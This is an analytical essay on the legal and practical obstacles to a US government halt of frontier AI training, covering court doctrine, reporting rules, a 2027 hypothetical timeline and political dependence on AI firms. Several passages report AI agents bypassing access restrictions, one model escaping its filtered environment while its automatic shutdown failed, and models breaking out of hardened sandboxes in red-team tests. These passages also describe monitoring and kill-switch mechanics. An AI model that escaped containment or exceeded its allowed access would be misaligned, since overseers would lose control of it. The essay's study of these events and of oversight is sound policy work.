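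Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that AI research would meet that standard, because AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to the bomb's. Their argument still holds for a general improvement in training, which might contribute to a disaster years later and would have many other uses. The argument is weaker for the cryptographic results that worried the NSA in 2026. A working method for breaking the encryption that banks use could do serious damage within days of publication, and officials could say exactly what the damage would be.

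A licensing requirement for models is easier to defend because it does not silence anyone in particular and because the law can include protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner challenged a state law that required him to submit films to a board of censors. The Supreme Court held that such a law must require a prompt decision, give quick access to a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Other cases also require clear standards. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing law with all these features would probably survive a challenge.

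Under *Freedman* the government would have to show that a model is dangerous, so Congress would lose much of the benefit of putting the burden on the developer. Mark and Scher do not resolve this difficulty. Congress could avoid it by making the licence content-neutral, meaning that approval does not depend on what the model says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without the full *Freedman* procedure, as long as officials followed adequate standards. A licence based on a developer's security and its control over its agents might qualify, but one based on the model's answers to biology questions might not. Even so, Mark and Scher think a narrow restriction aimed at weapons could survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test.

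### National security and the TikTok case

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. A ban would affect the speech of TikTok's 170 million American users. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used only intermediate scrutiny, because the law was justified by a concern unrelated to anyone's message, that China might obtain users' personal data. The justices gave weight to Congress's prediction of what China might do, without requiring proof that it had already happened.

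The Supreme Court's reasoning in the TikTok case would help the government defend a halt meant to prevent the theft of model weights, because that danger also has nothing to do with content. But the TikTok law was an act of Congress, passed after years of public debate, and the court relied only on the public record even though the government had offered secret evidence. An overnight order from a cabinet secretary would not deserve the same deference. The justices also stressed that a foreign adversary controlled the app, which is not true of OpenAI or Anthropic.

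The claim that worked for Anthropic in California was retaliation, which did not require a judge to treat AI as speech. The company had to show that it had spoken on a public issue, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech. Lin quoted Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and Trump's description of it as "radical left". Similar remarks about a developer's politics could make a halt harder to defend. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim under the 2018 Act because it thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

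### Was there a fair hearing?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a judge weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would put on the government.

A developer clearly has an interest in using its own chips, and it currently needs no permission to train a model, though a licensing law could require it. Mark and Scher think due process would pose few problems for licensing, but they advise Congress to state exactly when a developer acquires a right to develop a model. A company with a suspended licence could demand a hearing more easily than one that had never received a licence.

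The best precedent for a developer may be *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have had a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the order. Lin applied the same principle to Anthropic. She thought advance notice mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that it could interfere with installed models. A developer could make the same argument if officials ordered a halt after misreading test results.

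The government may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later, as with the racing licence in *Barry v. Barchi*. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors close a mine immediately if it threatens public safety. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The two Anthropic rulings differ on this point as well. Lin found nothing urgent enough to excuse the lack of notice. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then let the company contest it.

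A due process claim would therefore rarely prevent the first few days of a halt. It would be much stronger if officials refused for weeks to explain their concerns. They would not have to reveal classified sources but would probably have to disclose enough for the developer to respond.

### Would the government have to pay?

A developer could also demand compensation for a taking of its property, as the gold-mine owners did. This claim is a fallback, because a developer that won would receive money but not permission to resume. It would normally file the claim in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims.

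The general test for a taking comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court considered the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owner could still earn money from the terminal as a station. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the court applied the same test to a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe. It rejected the landowners' argument that a total ban, even a temporary one, should always bring compensation, reasoning that land recovers its value when a ban ends. But it suggested that judges should be suspicious of bans longer than a year.

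A model loses its value sooner than land does. If a developer's rivals release better models during a six-month halt, its unfinished model may be nearly worthless when training resumes, and its chips will be six months older. This is the developer's best argument for distinguishing its case from *Tahoe-Sierra*. The government could answer that the company still had its other models to sell, and that nobody investing in frontier AI after 2023 could have been surprised by regulation. It could also cite *Central Eureka*. A developer would probably lose a challenge to a halt of a month or two, but would have a serious argument after a year.

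A developer's claim for compensation would be much stronger if the government used the property itself. Officials who took over a data centre to run their own software, or seized the weights for the military, would almost certainly owe compensation. Owners may also have a claim when the government forces them to let others occupy their property. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation because the CDC's eviction ban had forced them to let tenants stay, even though the Supreme Court had already found that the CDC had no power to impose it. An order that only left a developer's machines idle would not force the developer to let anyone else use them.

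### Orders from a state

A state that ordered a halt would face most of the same challenges, since the Fourteenth Amendment applies the rules on speech, hearings and compensation to the states. xAI has tried to block a California law that makes developers disclose what they train their models on. A district court denied the company an injunction, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Disclosure is a much lighter burden than a halt, so a win for California would not settle much about whether a state could stop training.

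A developer would have two further arguments against a halt ordered by a state. One is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma, because Congress had given the president control over sanctions on that country. A developer could likewise argue that AI security is a national matter. But Congress has passed no law on frontier training that a state's halt would conflict with. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot override those laws by itself. The preemption argument would be strong only if Congress passed a bill that expressly displaced state rules.

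The other argument is that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to Congress, which limits how states can regulate it even when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Nearly all of those pigs lived in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people behave elsewhere. California could therefore probably ban the sale of a model trained without proper safeguards, wherever it was trained.

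A California order to stop machines in Texas would be more doubtful, because it would directly control conduct in another state. The court in *Ross* distinguished the pork law from an Illinois law it had struck down in 1982, which let the state block takeovers between people with no connection to Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic have a connection to California because both are headquartered in San Francisco. California could address its order to the managers there who decide whether the Texas run continues, but no court has decided whether that would be enough to make the order valid.

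## How quickly could a halt be imposed?

An order that would hold up in court can still come too late to stop a training run. Officials have to learn of the danger, obtain a legal power to act on it, issue the order, and get the company to carry it out. At OpenAI, the last step can now take less than a minute for at least some kinds of work. The time needed for the first step is the hardest to predict, because developers in the United States can legally keep most dangers that arise during training secret.

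### Learning of the danger

| Rule | What someone must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A training run that will pass the EU threshold | Two weeks |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
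| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An imminent catastrophic risk that a developer's outside verifier has found | 72 hours |

Most of these deadlines start only after an incident. A test showing that an unfinished model can break into a power grid's control systems does not count as an incident under the California or New York law. Developers also don't have to tell the federal government that a training run has started, since Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. California comes closest to requiring an early warning. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but normally only every three months. The EU's two-week notice alerts officials to an upcoming large model but includes little about what it will be able to do.

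OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the California and EU rules, applies to models deployed externally. It also covers internal use, but only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight.

A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. In June 2026 another of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and Australian authorities did not hear of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

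OpenAI has since tried to notice problems sooner. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that should issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. But the alerts go to OpenAI's own safety, security and research teams. The company announced its finding about Astra's hacking abilities on 18 August, 11 days after reaching it on 7 August, though it may have told officials privately sooner.

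In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues use to test the government's readiness, worried employees don't know which official to call. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by experts, regular government interviews with employees, and auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI began a private version of the auditor arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. These groups may well spot a danger before any government agency does, but no federal law requires them to report it to one.

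### Obtaining the power

If an existing statute covers the case, officials can usually write to one company without making a new rule. They need a rule to bind the whole industry or to change regulations that prevent them from acting. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer the significant ones and then wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. A 2009 study of 16 rules by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that they took about four years on average.

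An agency may skip notice and comment if it has good cause to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then publish a rule that takes effect at once and collect comments afterwards. Judges read this exception narrowly. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted it for a post-September 11 rule that let officials revoke the licences of pilots they considered a security threat. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court rejected it for a rule that helped one manufacturer keep selling engines that did not meet a pollution standard.

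A rule suspending certain training runs after a model had escaped and attacked a hospital would be more like the pilots' case. If officials had known of the danger for months, they would find it harder to justify skipping advance public comment, but they might still succeed. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed officials to skip this step for a Covid vaccination rule even though they had spent about two months preparing it.

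The Defense Production Act has its own, faster procedure for issuing regulations. They normally need at least 30 days of public comment, but officials can issue a temporary regulation immediately if urgent and compelling circumstances make waiting impracticable. Commerce could use this procedure to try to suspend, within days, the fair-sharing condition that makes it difficult to direct an order at a single developer. A judge would probably ask why Commerce needed to suspend a rule that protected companies as soon as it became an obstacle.

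Two House bills would authorize officials in advance to order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act defines the companies and incidents it covers, so DHS could probably issue an emergency order on the day the bill became law, before writing any rules. According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors' June draft contained no such power. The bill expressly covers development, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not, but unlike the Sanders–Casar ban, it would stop nothing until an official acted. It would also become the only means by which federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so passing it might prevent them from using export-control or defense-production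 powers in such an emergency.

Congress can pass a law in a day when its members agree on a text. On 6 March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, relying on a doubtful reading of a First World War law against trading with the enemy. On 9 March Congress received and passed a banking bill that approved what he had done. A president who halted AI training on weak legal authority could ask Congress to approve the halt afterwards in the same way.

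Seventy years later, on 23 September 2003, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC had no authority to run its national do-not-call list for telemarketers. Two days later, both houses of Congress voted to give the FTC that authority, and President Bush signed the bill on 29 September. But on the day of the votes, a judge in Colorado blocked the list on free-speech grounds, a problem the new law couldn't fix.

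On 28 November 2022, President Biden asked Congress to prevent a national rail strike, and he signed a law to do so on 2 December. The law imposed a settlement that negotiators had already written, so Congress did not have to draft one. The USA PATRIOT Act, which was much longer and more contested, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mark and Scher give the creation of the FAA as a slower example. Congress created the agency in response to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, and President Eisenhower signed the law nearly 26 months after the crash. A worrying test result from inside a company seems less likely to unite Congress than closed banks or a scheduled strike.

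### Issuing the order

Officials can draft an order in hours. Most of the delay comes from gathering evidence and getting departments to agree on it. The June letter and the 737 MAX grounding each took three days, but the drilling moratorium took 38 days.

During the pandemic, on 27 March 2020, President Trump told the health department to use the Defense Production Act to get ventilators from General Motors. The department announced the contract twelve days later, although the company had already been preparing to make the ventilators. A directive to stop training might take longer, because no administration has issued anything like it, or less time, because the government would not have to negotiate a price.

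Officials could save several days by deciding beforehand which findings would justify an order. Wasil and colleagues recommend writing plans for particular emergencies, possibly with agreed triggers, and testing those plans in regular drills.

### Carrying it out

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in its internet filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

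OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use with software tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company announced the pause partway through, hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI decided to abandon the run that had escaped and train a new model from scratch.

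This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August it had announced a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It chose the scope and length of both pauses, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to an order it opposed. They do show that a leading developer can interrupt frontier training for two weeks and then resume it.

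On 9 November OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its own work. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a job has to get permission each time it runs the model. Once Control Room has marked the job as stopped, its next request fails. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests to run a model until it is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw its public services.

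Control Room stops inference, so it would interrupt reinforcement learning but might not stop pre-training, which staff would then have to end some other way. Stopping a job may also not be enough if the model has moved its activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack its containment, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated.

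The 35 seconds start with a decision inside OpenAI. A government order would first have to reach the company's lawyers and managers, who would want to know which jobs it covered. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June, and a few hours is probably realistic for a cooperative developer. Officials would need longer to confirm that the machines had stopped, unless they already had inspectors on site.

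### How fast a court could lift the order

The developer could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order on the day the halt began. If granted, it would suspend the government's order until the judge could hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction. A temporary restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Judges can also grant a preliminary injunction in less than 14 days. On Friday 18 September 2020, the Commerce Department announced restrictions that would have largely shut down the Chinese messaging app WeChat in the United States from that Sunday. At the request of a group of users, a judge in San Francisco blocked the restrictions before they took effect.

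An injunction more often takes two or three weeks. Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing. The losing side can appeal at once, and the higher court can suspend the ruling for a few days while it reads the filings. The outcome can change several times. In November 2021 the Labor Department published a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid or tested. One appeals court suspended it the next day, another revived it on 17 December, and the Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January. A developer under a comparable order would have been free to train, then forbidden, then free again within ten weeks.

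In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy even for people who have not sued. A judge may now block a policy only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This would make little difference to a halt aimed at one developer. But if the government halted the whole industry and only Anthropic sued, an injunction might let Anthropic resume while the halt still applied to OpenAI and Google.

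Frontier developers could get around this fairly easily, because there are few enough of them to join one lawsuit and the ruling left class actions available. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a New Hampshire judge used a class action to protect affected children nationwide. The Supreme Court also left open whether judges can set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. Even if they can, this would not help developers against an industry-wide export control, which is exempt from that kind of review.

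### A dangerous discovery in February 2027

Suppose an American developer starts a 90-day training run on 4 January 2027. On 18 February, halfway through, a test shows that the model can break into the control systems of electricity grids. The company tells the Commerce Department the next day, and on 23 February officials decide to act. Suppose also that Congress has extended the Defense Production Act and passed the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced.

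| Date in 2027 | Step | Documented or estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | The developer tells Commerce | Estimate; no law requires the call |
| 23 February | Officials decide to act | Estimate |
| 23 February | An export-control letter takes effect, and foreign staff leave the project | Immediate effect documented in June 2026; date estimated |
| 27 February | The president signs a new statute, at the pace of the 2022 rail law | Four-day pace documented; a repeat is an optimistic estimate |
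| 7 March | A Defense Production Act directive stops the run | Estimate, based on the twelve days in 2020 |
| 9 March | The developer sues over the directive | Estimate |
| 17 March | DHS issues an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, after an incident on 1 March | 15-day reporting limit documented in the bill; the rest estimated |
| 26 March | A judge blocks the directive, and training resumes | 17-day pace documented in Anthropic's case; the outcome is an assumption |
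| 4 April | The run ends if nobody has stopped it | Assumption |

The export-control letter is the quickest, but American staff carry on and finish the run on 4 April or somewhat later.

The training run has 28 days left when the Defense Production Act directive halts it. If a judge blocks the directive on 26 March, the run can resume and finish on 23 April, 19 days later than it would have without the directive. The delay would be only a few days if the judge acted as quickly as in the WeChat case. If the judge refused to intervene, the halt could continue while the case went on.

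DHS could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act in February, because the discovery came from a structured test. The table therefore includes a further hypothetical event on 1 March, when the model gains unauthorized access to its own weights during ordinary training. The developer takes the full 15 days allowed to report it, and DHS issues its order the next day. If the developer reported it immediately, DHS could issue the order on 2 March. Either way, the developer could argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model or authorize a halt to training.

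Congress could in theory pass a new statute before the directive arrived. But at the pace of the PATRIOT Act, which followed an attack that everyone had seen, the president would sign it on 4 April, the day the run was due to end. If Congress had already passed the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could issue a provisional order on 23 February, with 40 days of training left. The order would expire on 9 April unless the Secretary made the written finding required for a final order, which could last another 90 days. Meanwhile, the developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the halt.

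Most of these dates depend on the developer's call on 19 February. If the developer told only California, in its next quarterly summary, the state might not find out until about 18 May, six weeks after the run ended.

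## Would a government that depends on frontier AI firms be willing to stop them?

Officials who learn of a dangerous training run in time, and have a statute that covers it, may still let it continue. The armed forces use frontier models, politicians fear losing a race with China, and much American investment depends on AI companies. If this reliance keeps growing, officials will have more to lose each year by ordering a halt, and they might never use their power to order one.

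An agency may rely on the models it already has, or on the better ones it expects next year. An agency that only wants to keep its current tools has less reason to object to stopping a training run than to withdrawing a model it uses every day, because stopping the run takes nothing away at first.

### The Pentagon's reliance on Claude

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, was about $14 billion by February 2026. Intelligence agencies mostly keep the value of their contracts secret, but press reports put the cloud computing contract Amazon won from the CIA in 2013 at $600 million.

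The size of a contract is a poor guide to how hard a tool is to remove. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), and the military had used it in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude also had a role in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even while punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon called Claude a "critical capability" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

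### Seven months to replace one supplier

On 27 February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing, "We don't need it, we don't want it" (ExecutiveGov). Most agencies had to stop immediately, but he gave the Pentagon six months (PBS). Hegseth immediately banned contractors from doing business with Anthropic, yet said the company would continue to supply his own department (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Within a week, CBS News reported that the military had used Claude in the war with Iran (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026).

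According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, putting a different model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. Contractors told Air Force Times that recertifying systems could take months. Some military users were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

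On 10 September, after the six months had run out, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that, according to the BBC's sources, the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. Pentagon officials have since confirmed that the military has stopped using it. The BBC reported this on 5 October, a little over seven months after Trump's order, in an article carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

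This is good evidence that reliance slows officials down, but weaker evidence that it stops them. During a war, the Pentagon dropped the only AI supplier on its classified networks and accepted the disruption. But it did so to gain more control over how it could use AI. Its stated demand was "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Officials might not accept the same disruption to make a model safer.

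The Pentagon also had other suppliers available. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI agreed to supply the classified networks, and xAI's Grok is now in use too. Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". Using several suppliers makes it easier for the government to cut off any one of them, but it wouldn't help if the government had to stop all of them at once.

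Michael also said that troops would have been at a disadvantage if the Pentagon's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". He was defending the change of supplier, but the same reasoning would apply to a halt in training, because the Pentagon wants future models as well as current ones.

Elsewhere in the department, staff still rely fairly little on frontier AI. One official told Vincent that, using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems, which didn't allow staff to build AI agents. A halt today would disrupt that office's work little, but the disruption would be greater once the department had given staff the tools they were asking for.

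### Fear of losing to China

In a May 2025 interview, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium.

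The longer a halt lasted, the more of their lead over China American developers would lose. If Chinese models are 90 days behind, as one source in the Geo News story suggested, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a two-week halt would use up about a sixth of that lead and a three-month halt all of it. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by training on the answers of American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of doing this on a large scale. If American developers released nothing new during a halt, Chinese companies would have no newer American models to train on, and their progress would probably slow.

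Competition with China can also be a reason to halt a training run. Officials might pause a run if they thought spies were about to steal the model's weights, because continuing would then help China more than pausing. American intelligence officials had a similar fear about the cryptography results.

A government that fears China has much more reason to avoid halting a model's training than to avoid halting its release. If it keeps a finished model off the market, it still has the capability and may keep it from its rivals, whereas if it stops the training run, nobody in the country gets the capability. Officials worried about both China and a dangerous model would be inclined to let the developer finish the model and then control who could use it.

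### AI and the economy

Jason Furman, who advised President Obama on the economy, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software was 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of the growth in output. The 92 percent figure overstates the country's dependence on AI, because it covers all kinds of computing, some of the equipment was imported, and Furman thought other industries would have grown faster without the AI boom. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, cited a press estimate that AI accounted for half of economic growth. He wrote that a reversal "would risk recession" and that "We can't afford to go backwards." He would presumably have raised the same objection to a safety halt, though he wasn't discussing one.

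The government also has some of its own money at risk. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel.

A halt at one developer would mostly move customers to its competitors. In an industry-wide halt to training, developers would still earn money from existing models, but investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. They might sell their holdings as soon as they thought the halt would last, so the economic damage could begin well before customers noticed a difference.

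Restrictions on release have already raised this concern. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that after the June export order and the delay of GPT-5.6, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' revenue. Less than two weeks later, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general release. Rozenshtein had predicted in June that the government would want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

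### What did officials really stop in 2026?

The government took a leading model off the market in June and later reportedly got three companies to pause a line of research, so it was not too dependent on AI firms to act. It is less clear whether it was trying to stop a dangerous capability from existing or to decide who could have it.

The June order fits the second description better. It was aimed at foreigners, and Commerce restored trusted partners' access to Mythos 5 before it released Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. That sequence suggests the concern was who used the model rather than the model itself. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

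The order also had little effect on the Pentagon, because it covered only the two new models. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic "out of our building—forever", although his department was still using Claude on classified systems. HSF Kramer describes the government's general approach similarly, saying that it wants unfettered access to AI for its own purposes, including war, while it limits access to the most advanced models abroad.

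The cryptography pause comes closer to a halt in development. If the anonymous sources are right, the government stopped American researchers from finding something out while Chinese developers carried on. That put the US at a disadvantage, and it is the best evidence so far that fear of China does not always keep the government from stopping research.

However, the NSA's work includes breaking codes, and the first look it wants at significant findings would give it more of that capability. The critic Christopher Soghoian accused the government of "nationalising" the research. But VandeHei reports that the NSA warned the public about weak encryption sooner than even the companies expected, and published instructions for replacing it. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep quiet. The NSA may have wanted both to protect American systems and to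 get the first look.

Neither case tested whether officials would stop a training run. They had an opportunity in September, after an OpenAI model got out of its restricted environment, but the company paused training on its own, and no federal order is publicly known. At the time, the Pentagon was moving its work from Claude to OpenAI's models, among others. The absence of a known order is weak evidence that OpenAI got gentler treatment because the military needed it, since officials have much less reason to order a halt when a company has already stopped.

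"The government" is also several departments with different interests. Commerce issued the June order, while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use the models in operations. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. Commerce might therefore be willing to order a halt that the Pentagon would resist. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the intelligence agencies could object to an order through the director of national intelligence but could not veto it.

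### A halt that exempts the government

A president who wanted to stop a dangerous model but keep it available to the government could exempt government use. Existing laws make similar exemptions. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Navy's reactors don't need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although they have a strict safety programme of their own.

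Whether such an exemption makes sense depends on the danger. If officials fear that criminals will use a finished model to write powerful cyberweapons, withdrawing it from the public and leaving it with the NSA would deal with most of that risk. But suppose an unfinished model has tried to copy its own weights to outside computers. If the order bans commercial training but lets the developer continue under a Pentagon contract, the model will keep training on the same machines and be just as likely to escape. An exemption could still be defensible if it required the developer to move the work to an isolated, better-guarded site, because the move would reduce the risk.

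An exemption would also leave the government as the only user of the country's most capable model. This is a practical worry because the government's dispute with Anthropic began partly over mass surveillance of Americans.

In court, the developer would argue that officials who kept using the model didn't believe their own warning. Judges take this kind of argument seriously in free-speech cases. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the justices doubted the state's stated reason when it had left other violent entertainment alone. But the government doesn't have to address every part of a problem at once, and in the TikTok case the Court accepted a law that singled out one app.

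The dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic suggests that the government can keep using a product for a time without losing its case. The D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported, while the military was still finishing its move away from Claude. A judge can accept that replacing a tool safely takes time. An open-ended exemption for new training would be harder to defend, because the government would be continuing the activity it had called too dangerous for anyone else. The developer could probably make best use of the exemption as evidence of a milder alternative, arguing that if the run is safe enough to continue under guard for the Pentagon, it could continue under the same guard for the company.

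### "The Closing Window"

Governments could also wait so long that a halt would no longer work. In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) examines how that might happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long campaigned for a stop to the most dangerous AI development. The paper starts from a halt that would include an international ban on training runs above a certain amount of computing, chips gathered in monitored data centres, limits on some research, and inspections to check that other countries are complying.

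It then lists 15 developments that could undermine such a ban. Chips might spread too widely to track. Developers might learn to train large models across many small sites, or with far less computing power. A dangerous model might already exist, or its weights might be public. Governments might also lose the political will for a ban because of dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies, or distrust between countries. Barnett rates five of the developments, all technical, as almost impossible to reverse; six, including dependence on AI, as difficult to reverse; and four, including company influence, as reversible.

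Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers save many copies during training. Once a dangerous model exists, a government could order its deletion, but it would have no reliable way to prove to a rival that every copy was gone. A halt before training ends is therefore worth much more than one a month after it ends.

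The evidence on efficiency is much less precise. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 of the same chips after three years, which inspectors could still find. At the fast rate, it would need less than one. Depending on the rate, governments could have years to act or almost no time.

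The paper's definition of a dangerous model is also a problem, because it includes any model that can substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, or that someone could modify to do so. If Amodei was right in September about how much AI had sped up AI development, the world may already have passed one of the points that Barnett calls almost impossible to reverse. Barnett concedes that there are no clear "points of no return", and so advises governments to act early. This is sensible as caution, but officials would still have no way to tell whether they were acting early enough.

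The political part is the least developed. The reversibility ratings are the author's judgments, and the paper gives no method for them. It assumes that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also enforce the rules against other countries, which leaves out much of the difficulty of getting them that worried. The threats it lists are to a long, worldwide ban. A government that wanted to stop one company for two weeks wouldn't need to track every chip or inspect a Chinese data centre.

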